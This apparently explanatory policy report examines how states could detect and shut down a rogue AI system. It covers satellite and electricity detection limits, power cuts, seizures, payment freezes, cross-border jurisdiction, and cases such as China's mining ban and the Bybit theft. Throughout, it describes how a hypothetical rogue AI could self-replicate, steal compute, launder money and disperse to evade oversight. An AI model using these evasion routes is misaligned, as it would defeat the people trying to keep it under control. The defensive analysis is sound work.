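Manufacturers' figures are similar. Lenovo Press lists 135 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip before the building's cooling. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 56 kilowatts for a rack of 32 closely related chips, or 1.75 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% under Epoch AI's usual assumptions, so the total is probably between 2.1 and 2.6 kilowatts per chip.

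No data centre that Epoch AI tracks could yet power a million GB300s, which would need about 1,900 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts, also excluding cooling. On the same measure, Colossus 2, which Epoch AI had ranked first in September, had 946 megawatts, about half of what a million GB300s would need.

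In the earlier example, the opponent that grew from 1,000 chips to about 10,600 would have increased its electricity use from 2 megawatts to 22. If it kept all the chips in one building, that building's demand would have risen from that of a large hotel to that of a factory. If it had hijacked them one at a time in other people's data centres, its electricity use would not have stood out anywhere.

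### Finding a site from outside

Satellites can find most AI data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 4,700 GB300s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The sites can be identified by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are very unusual on such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

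A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Sharper drone pictures don't help much in identifying a site if nothing about it looks unusual.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

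Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Chips that run all the time draw about the same power at 3 a.m. as at noon, while most commercial buildings use far less at night. But factories, cold stores and bitcoin mines also have flat demand. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, even with factories of that size included. Checking for 0.1-megawatt sites would be much harder, because the United States alone has millions of businesses that could plausibly draw that much day and night.

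This is roughly what each method would reveal about a site that nobody had tried to hide:

| Site | GB300 chips | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | about 50 | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual for a business |
| 1 MW | about 470 | Probably not enough to identify it | A long list of possible sites |
| 10 MW | about 4,700 | Usually enough | A list short enough to check |
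| 100 MW | about 47,000 | Enough | Enough |

An electricity bill can still expose a small site if it is unusually high for that type of building. A hundred GB300s use as much electricity as about 170 average American homes, so they would stand out on the bill for a house or a supposedly empty warehouse, but not on a supermarket's.

Thermal images can also help identify data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a data centre may stay in a narrow temperature range all day, which these images can show. The satellite company SatVu has published a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Texas that shows the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds.

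An owner can keep a site out of the electricity company's records by generating power off the grid. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that underwater data centres and others with good security would be hard to find. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment can help identify underground sites, but only if investigators already have a location in mind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with computing power equal to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger would be difficult to conceal.

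Company records help limit how many chips could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. But Epoch AI had found the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

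### Cutting the power

A site's operator can usually turn it off fastest. Staff know which rack is which, and can shut down one rack or the whole building. If they refuse, the electricity company can disconnect the site from the grid. A very large data centre often has its own substation, so disconnecting it need not affect the neighbours. A small one may share a cable with other businesses, and somebody may have to disconnect it by hand on site.

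Governments already cut power to data centres for other reasons. In March 2026, authorities in the United Arab Emirates cut the power to a cluster of Amazon data centres after a fire (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*). A 2025 Texas law requires most new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for reducing their supply in a grid emergency. Lawmakers wrote it to deal with power shortages, but a defender with the legal authority could use the same equipment.

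Backup power delays the effect of cutting off electricity. Data centres commonly have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre, so 10,000 GB300s would need about 5,700 litres an hour. A 30,000-litre tanker would run them for just over five hours, and police could stop the next one at the gate. A hundred GB300s would need only 57 litres an hour, so two days' fuel, about 2,700 litres, would fit in a tank behind a shop.

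In two days, an AI agent copying itself at the pace of Air and colleagues' agents could make 48 to 96 copies if it found enough suitable servers. The defender should therefore cut the network connection before the power, or at the same time. Even then, an operator with a satellite link or a mobile connection might get the model weights out.

Some sites do not depend on the public grid. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the owner of the Memphis data centre installed gas turbines for it just across the state border in Mississippi. An order to the electricity company in Tennessee would not stop the turbines. The defender would also have to shut off the gas or send someone to the turbines, which should be easy enough in the United States but would be impossible in an uncooperative country.

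### Searching a building and seizing machines

Cutting the power leaves the chips and the stored weights with their owner, who can start again somewhere else. To prevent that, the police have to take the hardware or guard it. Once they have a warrant, they must secure the building, isolate its network and work out which machines to take, which can be hard in a shared data centre where dozens of customers may have racks side by side.

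Investigators also have to decide whether to switch a machine off immediately. Turning it off stops the AI but erases the working memory, which may contain encryption keys or the addresses of other copies. Saving that information first gives the AI more time to act. If they have already cut the machine's network connection, a short wait is probably worth the risk.

Police can search the right building and still miss chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that owners could keep chips in secret rooms or move them during an inspection to areas already checked. It's easy to move a few servers, but not 139 liquid-cooled racks that each weigh more than a tonne. At a site that large, the police would probably seal the building and leave the machines in place.

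In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, a company that hosted criminal websites in a former NATO bunker. Thick walls did not protect the servers from a state that controlled the land around them, but raiding this one building took years of investigation and more than 600 officers.

That makes dispersal a serious problem. One raid can remove 10,000 chips if they are all in one place. If they are spread over 100 sites, the police have to raid three on the first day to reach the 3% removal rate from the earlier example, and nearly as many each day after.

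### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The largest real test of these methods began in June 2021, when China banned bitcoin mining. Miners try to earn new bitcoins by running specialised computers that make huge numbers of guesses. These computers use a lot of electricity, and the Chinese state controls the country's grid. Before the ban, about half of the world's mining took place in China, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

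The ban did not end Bitcoin mining in China, though at first it seemed to. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's share of the world's mining power fell to about zero in July and August 2021, but jumped to 22.3% in September and was still 21.1% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

The Cambridge researchers doubt that so much mining could have stopped and restarted within weeks, because building or finding hidden sites takes longer. Their location data comes from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings), and miners can fake their location by connecting through another country. Many Chinese miners probably kept working after the ban but hid their location until the danger seemed to have passed. The zero figure for China is therefore almost certainly wrong. The later figures are more believable but still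 uncertain, since the same data show sizeable shares for Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining.

The ban still had a large effect. By December 2021, total mining power had almost returned to its pre-ban level, at 194 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. If China had half of a similar total before the ban, its mining power fell by some 60%, from roughly 97 exahashes per second to a calculated 40 or so in January 2022. But China's reported mining power had grown by about 30% since September. Either the remaining miners were adding machines faster than the authorities removed them, or more of them had stopped hiding.

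Later estimates suggest that the authorities never fully stopped Bitcoin mining in China. In late 2025 Hashrate Index, a website that tracks the industry, put the country's share of global mining at about 14%, the third largest in the world.

Much of the rest had moved to other countries. American mining power rose from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 43 in August, and Kazakhstan reached 18% of the world total. After power shortages, Kazakhstan raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones, and its share fell to 13%. A country that welcomes energy-intensive computing may restrict it later if electricity runs short, which could help a defender whose opponent has moved abroad.

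The underground miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. An opponent with many small groups of AI chips could do the same, especially if each copy of its model needed only one chip. The Chinese case is a bad sign for the defender because a state with wide powers over its grid and citizens apparently left about 40% of the targeted activity running after seven months.

Training a large model would be harder to hide in this way. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can put ten in one shed and ten in another, but training chips have to stay synchronized. Cruzes also notes that air cooling alone becomes impractical above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. A full rack of GB300s draws 135 kilowatts, so it needs liquid cooling, which few sheds have. The owner could avoid the need for liquid cooling by using smaller servers and spreading them out.

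An AI operator can afford much more expensive electricity than a cryptocurrency miner can. SemiAnalysis gives a retail rental price of $5 an hour for a GB300, which is about $2.36 for each kilowatt-hour used by the chip and its share of the equipment. Diesel power at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour would take about a fifth of that. Losing a cheap supply would reduce an AI operator's profit, but it can put a miner out of business because electricity is a miner's main running cost.

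China may also have tried less hard than a state would against a dangerous AI system. Hidden miners wasted electricity and broke financial rules but did not threaten lives. In an emergency, a government could use far more inspectors and offer rewards for information. However, it would have a harder time measuring its success, because hidden AI systems have no equivalent of the monthly location figures from mining pools.

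### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

A state that cannot send police to a data centre can attack it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. The sites' guards, fences and cameras were there to stop intruders rather than drones, and buildings of that size are hard to hide.

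The damage was worse than it first seemed. A second group of data centres in Bahrain failed in April, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. Iran claimed another strike in July, this time with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). In September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Amazon had designed each region to survive the loss of one zone, but not of several.

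So a few cheap drones can put very expensive computing sites out of action for months, but the strikes did not destroy most of the work done there. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI system with its weights stored elsewhere could recover in the same way if it found new chips.

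A defending state would bomb a building only as a last resort. It has no reason to bomb one that its own police can enter, and bombing one in another country could start a war. Sabotage might be less provocative. Both would be more selective than an electromagnetic pulse, which would damage everyone's electronics over a wide area.

### A model of competition between states

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have mapped how states could attack each other's AI infrastructure. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) groups cabinets of AI servers into data centres and adds these up to get a country's total computing power. The total can grow only if the country has enough chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When one of these runs short, the country invests in more of it, but new supply takes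 time.

The delays affect which target to choose. Suppose a rival has many spare chips but barely enough electricity. Destroying some of its working chips would make little difference at first, because the rival could replace them with spares, but destroying a substation would idle working chips until engineers repaired it. That could take many months if they had to order a large transformer.

Clancy and Naugle describe relationships between these factors but do not quantify them, so their model can't show how much computing power a given attack would remove. It also leaves out improvements in the efficiency of AI models, which would let a damaged country do more with its remaining chips. Because the model is about competing states, it is of little use for analysing a rogue AI that rents a few machines.

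The model is symmetrical, so each state can attack the other's resources in the same ways. The defender may have more to lose, because a large advantage in computing power usually means large, visible data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion. That is more than 5% of the world's AI compute at one publicly known address. The defender can keep copies of its restricted AI at several smaller sites, as Amazon's customers did with their data, but a training run that needs all of Colossus 2 could not run anywhere else.

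## Banks, payments and cryptocurrency

An opponent that does not own its chips has to rent or steal them. A GB300 rents for $5 an hour, so a fleet of 10,000 would cost $1.2 million a day. If the defender can stop the payments, the hosting companies will probably cut off the opponent's access, as they do with customers who don't pay.

This does not work against an opponent that steals its compute. Ee and colleagues think that stealing cloud login details is one of the easiest ways for an autonomous hacking agent to get access to chips. Such an agent would already be good at this, and it would leave no payment trail of its own. They therefore treat these agents as depending mainly on compute and only "to a lesser extent" on money.

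Human labor is harder for an AI agent to steal than chips. An agent may trick a few people into working for nothing, but most will want money they can spend on food and rent, which usually requires a bank account in somebody's name.

### How an agent could earn money

An agent could earn money legally by working, trading or asking for donations. Google and Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, have built payment systems that let software agents pay each other directly. Ee and colleagues suggest that an agent could use these systems to sell services, such as finding software flaws for a reward. They do not know how much it could earn, and it might still need forged documents or a human helper to set up accounts.

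Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with a large online following, has already become rich on paper through donations. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000. An anonymous user then created a related cryptocurrency and gave the chatbot some of it, and its value rose after the chatbot promoted it. People gave partly because the project was new and funny, so a second agent would probably receive less.

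Theft, fraud or extortion could bring in more money. According to the study, the main constraint is turning the proceeds into money the agent can safely spend. With an ordinary bank account, the agent could buy almost anything, but the bank could freeze the account. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check, but fewer companies accept cryptocurrency. One seller of compute that takes payments from agents claims to have hundreds of H100s, far fewer than the large cloud companies have. Its customers pay in stablecoins, tokens that usually track the dollar, and the companies that issue them can freeze them.

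### Who can stop a payment

Financial control is spread over many organisations, and each sees only some of the money.

| Method | Who acts | How fast | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Before the account opens | Their own customers |
| Refusing payments | Card networks and payment processors | Seconds for one payment, days to drop a client | Payments on their own network |
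| Transaction monitoring | Banks and blockchain tracing companies | Minutes to flag a transfer, up to 30 days for an American bank to report it (60 if it has no suspect) | Banks see their customers' payments; tracing companies see all transfers on public blockchains, but not the owners' names |
| Sanctions lists | Governments | Immediately after publication, but preparing a listing can take months | Nothing directly, as they rely on banks and exchanges |
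| Freezing stablecoins | The company that issued them | Under an hour in the best cases | Every wallet that holds its token, but no bitcoin or ether |

Payment companies can seriously damage an organisation that depends on small donations. In December 2010 PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling payments to WikiLeaks within ten days of its first release of American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue, and in October 2011 it suspended publishing to raise money. But it survived, partly on bitcoin donations.

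Stablecoin issuers have become more important because criminals use their tokens heavily. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of the value of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025. Issuers could not or would not have frozen all of this, because a large part was in a rouble token whose issuer is itself under American sanctions.

### The Bybit theft

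On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, almost all of it in ether or tokens tied to ether. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

Hacken, a blockchain security company, reports that researchers identified the first addresses involved in the Bybit theft within 18 minutes. Analysts followed the funds across 12 blockchains, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, and about $40 million was soon frozen or recovered at exchanges with a central operator.

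The thieves moved much larger sums in the meantime. Ee and colleagues note that the thieves laundered $160 million within 48 hours. By 20 March they had exchanged 86% of the stolen ether for another cryptocurrency, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive said investigators had lost track of about 28% of the stolen money. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* later put the missing share at more than 60%, or over $868 million, using Bybit's own data.

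Bybit said in a statement carried by the news agency AAP in August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million, or 3% of what it lost, and that about $30.5 million more, or 2%, was frozen. The same month, an American court let Bybit demand identities, balances and transaction histories from platforms linked to the United States. Whale Alert's *Bybit Wins U.S. Court Order to Trace $1.5B Hack Funds* (2026) notes that most of the money was already hard to trace when Bybit sued.

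An AI system that kept 95% of a $1.5 billion theft could rent 10,000 GB300s for more than three years. In practice it would keep less, because laundering is expensive. The Wilson Center expects the North Korean government to receive far less than the full $1.5 billion.

Smaller sums can be easier to stop. In one case Hacken describes, about $150,000 of the Bybit money reached an exchange, which led to its seizure. That sum would have rented the three machines in the earlier example for almost three years. But much of the industry was looking for the Bybit money, and few people would look as hard for $150,000 stolen from a small business.

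### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. The tracing company TRM Labs attributes this theft to TraderTraitor too.

Some of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the issuer Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze 28% of the stolen money.

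The total frozen soon reached nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. This included money frozen by the Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over one of the blockchains. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze.

Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen by 22 November. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered.

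The difference between 5% and 45% comes mostly from what the hackers stole, though the Binance figure is also much more recent and includes money that may never return to its owners. An opponent that knows about the freezes will try not to hold stablecoins for long. But it may need them again to pay for things, because many sellers prefer a currency with a stable price.

Even the larger freeze left the country with a huge sum. TRM Labs estimates that North Korean hackers have stolen $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026 alone. Years of sanctions and tracing have made this business harder but have not stopped it.

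### Tornado Cash and property without an owner

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that makes it harder to see who sent cryptocurrency to whom. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

Most sanctions target a person or a company, but the core of Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Its developers gave up their ability to change the main ones in 2020. After US sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, the money flowing into it fell by 68% in 30 days, according to Chainalysis. The rest kept flowing because nobody could switch the programs off.

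Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, which relied on its emergency economic powers over property in which foreigners have an interest. The district court sided with the Treasury. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court reasoned that Tornado Cash was an entity, that the contracts were property, and that the organisation running the service had an interest in them because they earned it money.

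On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed this decision. It held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The ruling does not protect every program on a blockchain. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes these contracts from ones that an operator can update or disconnect.

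The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but the government could still prosecute the people behind it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

Even if a rogue AI has no owner, most of what it uses is still property. The hosting company owns the server and can delete the model from it, whereas nobody can delete Tornado Cash from the blockchain. The coins in the AI's wallet are probably property too, since whoever has the keys can stop anyone else from using them.

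The bigger problem for the Treasury is still that there may be no foreign person with an interest in that property. The district court's argument would not help much, because no organisation of people would be earning money from the software. If the Treasury listed the AI's wallets anyway, banks and exchanges would probably obey first and leave the legal dispute to the courts, as Anthropic did with the Fable 5 order.

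Stolen money is easier to deal with because American prosecutors can bring a forfeiture action against the money itself, without naming an owner, and the victims can claim it back. A stablecoin issuer can also freeze tokens under its own terms without waiting for a sanctions listing. The law is hardest to apply to an AI with no owner that earns its money honestly, because there may be no crime, no victim and no foreign person to sanction.

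The appeals court's ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Congress could also close the gap by letting the Treasury block assets controlled by an AI system that has no identifiable owner.

### Ransomware payments

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files or threaten to publish stolen data unless the victim pays. An autonomous agent could do the same, so the gangs' income gives some idea of how well a defender can cut off this source of money.

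The share of ransomware victims who pay has dropped sharply. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis figures of 78.9% in 2022, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. But the number of claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and the median payment more than quadrupled, to nearly $60,000. Total payments fell only slightly, from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025. SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates* reports that the 2025 figure could still rise to $900 million as investigators find more payments.

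The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when the number of ransomware victims reached a record 2,830, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that when gangs had only stolen data, nearly 80% of the victims Coveware helped that quarter paid nothing. The median payment among Coveware's clients was $400,000.

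Victims are more willing to pay a ransom when they cannot use their files. In a 2026 survey by the security company Sophos, 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data, close to the average of the previous four years. These surveys cover different groups of victims, so their payment rates are not directly comparable.

The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen more because of the victims than because of banks. SC Media mentions better incident response and stricter regulation as possible reasons. A company with good backups has less need to pay for its files, and Coveware adds that victims cannot check whether a gang has deleted stolen data. Governments don't need to know who the attacker is to encourage companies to keep backups and to refuse to pay for deletion.

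State control of payments helps more against a large operation than a small one. An agent running on three rented machines could cover its costs for almost eight years with one payment of $400,000, while an agent running on 10,000 GB300s would need three such payments every day.

### Freezing money or following it

Ee and colleagues propose that financial companies let only certified or registered AI agents open accounts or make payments above a certain size. Similar rules could apply when an agent exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money. They expect the larger platforms to comply and many decentralised ones to avoid the rules. An opponent would then have to use smaller markets, where it could buy less. The payment threshold would have to be very low to affect the three-machine agent, which spends at most $144 a day.

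Such small payments are also easy to overlook. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The three-machine agent's yearly rent is less than a millionth of that. The estimate also shows that illicit payments can be identified without being stopped, since Chainalysis could identify these flows well enough to add them up.

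On this evidence, financial control is better at revealing who is spending money than at cutting off their money. In the Bybit case, investigators had the first addresses in 18 minutes but have recovered only 3% of the money in a year and a half. Farrell and Newman distinguish between watching a network and blocking it, and for most cryptocurrency the defender can only watch, with stablecoins the main exception.

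Monitoring payments is most useful when the opponent pays for compute. A transfer to a hosting company connects a wallet to an account, and the company knows which machines that account uses. Suppose the defender finds 2% of the opponent's chips each day by technical means and can shut down three quarters of those. It then removes 1.5% a day, which is too little to stop an opponent that grows by 2.3% a day. If payment records reveal another 1.5% of the chips each day, the defender removes about 2.6% a day and the opponent starts to shrink, even if nobody freezes any of its money.

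Freezing a wallet, like closing a cloud account, ends the chance to watch how it is used. If the wallet holds a few thousand dollars, it may be better to wait and see which servers the money pays for, but waiting is too risky with a billion dollars because thieves can launder much of it within days.

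## AI systems run from outside the defender's territory

A state's power to search a building or order a company to close an account mostly ends at its border. If copies of an AI system run in data centres in the United States, Finland and India, American police can enter only the one in the United States. An opponent that understands this has a good reason to keep some of its copies abroad.

### How far a state's orders reach

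Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules for people and companies. A state can often make rules about conduct abroad, but it normally needs the other state's consent to enforce them there. A Federal Judicial Center guide for judges (2014) explains that American officers may not simply travel to another country and carry out searches or arrests.

A state can still reach servers abroad through the companies that own them. If a company has offices, staff or money in the country, a court can order it to act on a machine elsewhere and fine it if it refuses. The European Union has applied a similar principle to electronic evidence since 18 August 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the provider must comply wherever it stores the data. A German prosecutor can therefore send an order directly to a hosting company's representative in Ireland. *Data Disclosure* says the rules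 also cover cloud companies and domain registrars, and that a second type of order protects data from deletion for 60 days.

These orders require a company to hand over or keep data, but not to shut anything down. They can help the defender find copies of an AI system, since the records may show who rented a server and what else that customer rents. According to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Netherlands and many other member states had not finished implementing the rules when they took effect.

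Countries without large technology companies have less reach abroad. American law generally bars US communications companies from giving stored content directly to foreign governments, according to ZwillGen, though they may hand over other data. Indian police who wanted the files in an American cloud account would usually have to ask the US government. Because American companies dominate the cloud market, an American defender has an advantage that most other states lack.

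### Willing, weak and rival hosts

The defender's options against a server abroad depend mainly on the government there. A willing government acts on request, while a rival refuses even though it could help. A weak government would like to help but lacks the staff, the laws or the control over its territory.

When the foreign government is willing to help, the formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence or carry out a search on its behalf. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), based on replies from about 40 countries, found that answers normally took 6 to 24 months and that investigators gave up on many requests. The European Commission's *E-evidence* page gives an average of 10 months and compares this with the faster routes inside the EU. The last column of the table shows how much an opponent would grow while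 the defender waits if it doubled every 30 days and nobody removed any of it.

| Route | Time to get the data | Opponent's growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | 10 months on average | About 1,000-fold |
| European Investigation Order | Up to 120 days | 16-fold |
| European Production Order | Up to 10 days | 26% |
| European Production Order in an emergency | Up to 8 hours | Less than 1% |

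Even eight hours could be too long at the very start of an outbreak, when the number of copies might double every hour.

Obtaining electronic evidence from abroad is still slow. The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, surveyed judges and prosecutors about their work in 2024. Slow procedures were one of the main problems with countries outside the EU for 73% of them, and 41% had asked a foreign company for data that no longer existed by the time they sent the request.

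Police in different countries often contact each other directly instead of sending formal requests. The Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated that they did so 10 to 50 times as often. Courts often cannot accept information shared this way as evidence, but that matters less if the defender wants to stop a copy of an AI system rather than convict somebody. For example, Finnish police could open their own investigation on a tip from the FBI and call the hosting company the same day.

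Friendly governments can still refuse requests for help. Many of them help only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, and an AI system that rents servers with honestly earned money may have committed no crime in either. Australia's law also requires its attorney-general to refuse any request that would harm the country's sovereignty, security or national interest.

If the host government is weak, the defender can offer to do much of the work itself. Before the Russian invasion of 2022, for example, US Cyber Command sent a team to Ukraine, at the government's invitation, to look for intruders in Ukrainian networks. If a hosting company ignores its own government, the defender can also ask the larger networks that carry its traffic to disconnect it, as McColo's carriers did in 2008. A weak host government therefore tends to delay the defender without stopping it, but the delays add up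 if the opponent has copies in 20 such countries.

A rival state may refuse to help even if it has signed an agreement to do so. The United States has a mutual legal assistance agreement even with China (K&L Gates, 2017). Rivals sometimes cooperate when it suits them. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation soon ended.

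### Operation Endgame and the return of StealC

States can achieve a good deal when they are willing to act together. Operation Endgame is a series of joint actions against the malware that ransomware gangs use to get into company networks. In June 2026, police from Canada, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States spent two weeks attacking the malware networks SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, with help from Microsoft and other companies. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that they took action against 326 servers and 142 domains. They also identified and flagged more than €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency so that the owners could not easily spend it.

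The defenders used AI for part of this work. Schurter (2026), in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*, reports that it helped investigators and Microsoft disable more than 200 servers.

Less than five months later, on 12 November 2026, Europol and nine countries moved against StealC again, along with two other kinds of malware (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). This time police seized 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*). Either StealC's operators had rebuilt their network or the first operation had missed a large part of it.

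Anyone who still has the software and knows how to run it can easily replace a seized server. An AI system could likewise be restored if its weights survived on a single machine in a haven. Repeated takedowns can still be worthwhile because the operators lose money and time with each one, but the defender has to keep doing them. Police also need time to prepare a strike in several countries at once, and an AI system that copies itself quickly may spread before they are ready.

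### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

Cooperation between states also depends on their agreeing about who is responsible. RAND, an American research organisation, tested this in an exercise about an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs with different participants, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

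Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten had worked as government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups. Everyone in the last group had government experience, compared with one of the twelve people in the third.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power supply across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. By the second turn, set a week later, the government had learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

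In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from moving against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents could spread further.

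The United States would find it very difficult to mobilise forces in the Taiwan Strait while asking the Chinese government for access and trust. The players therefore wanted better ways of tracing an attack to its source, and they wanted both governments to set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis. A clever opponent could exploit the same problem by leaving false traces of Chinese hackers, which could turn the United States against the country whose help the US needed most.

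The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and drones. A government can take most of these measures on its own territory. This domestic control is an advantage because a defender can, for example, cut off a suspicious data centre in Ohio before deciding whether China is responsible.

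Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is partly due to the scenario, in which the agents had spread worldwide by the second turn. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would want in such a crisis, and of what they believe the government lacks, than of whether any particular measure would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly.

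### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

The hardest case is a system that a rival state runs on its own territory, with its own power and money. The defender can remove the system's code from machines at home, as the FBI did with routers hijacked by Volt Typhoon, and it can withhold chips, but neither step turns the system off. To do that, the defender has to persuade or harm the rival.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of damage could be enough to deter a state from building a superintelligent AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. A state whose rival is close to building such an AI would fear that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. It would therefore have a strong reason to wreck the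 project before it succeeds, and the three argue that a government that expects this will not try to build one.

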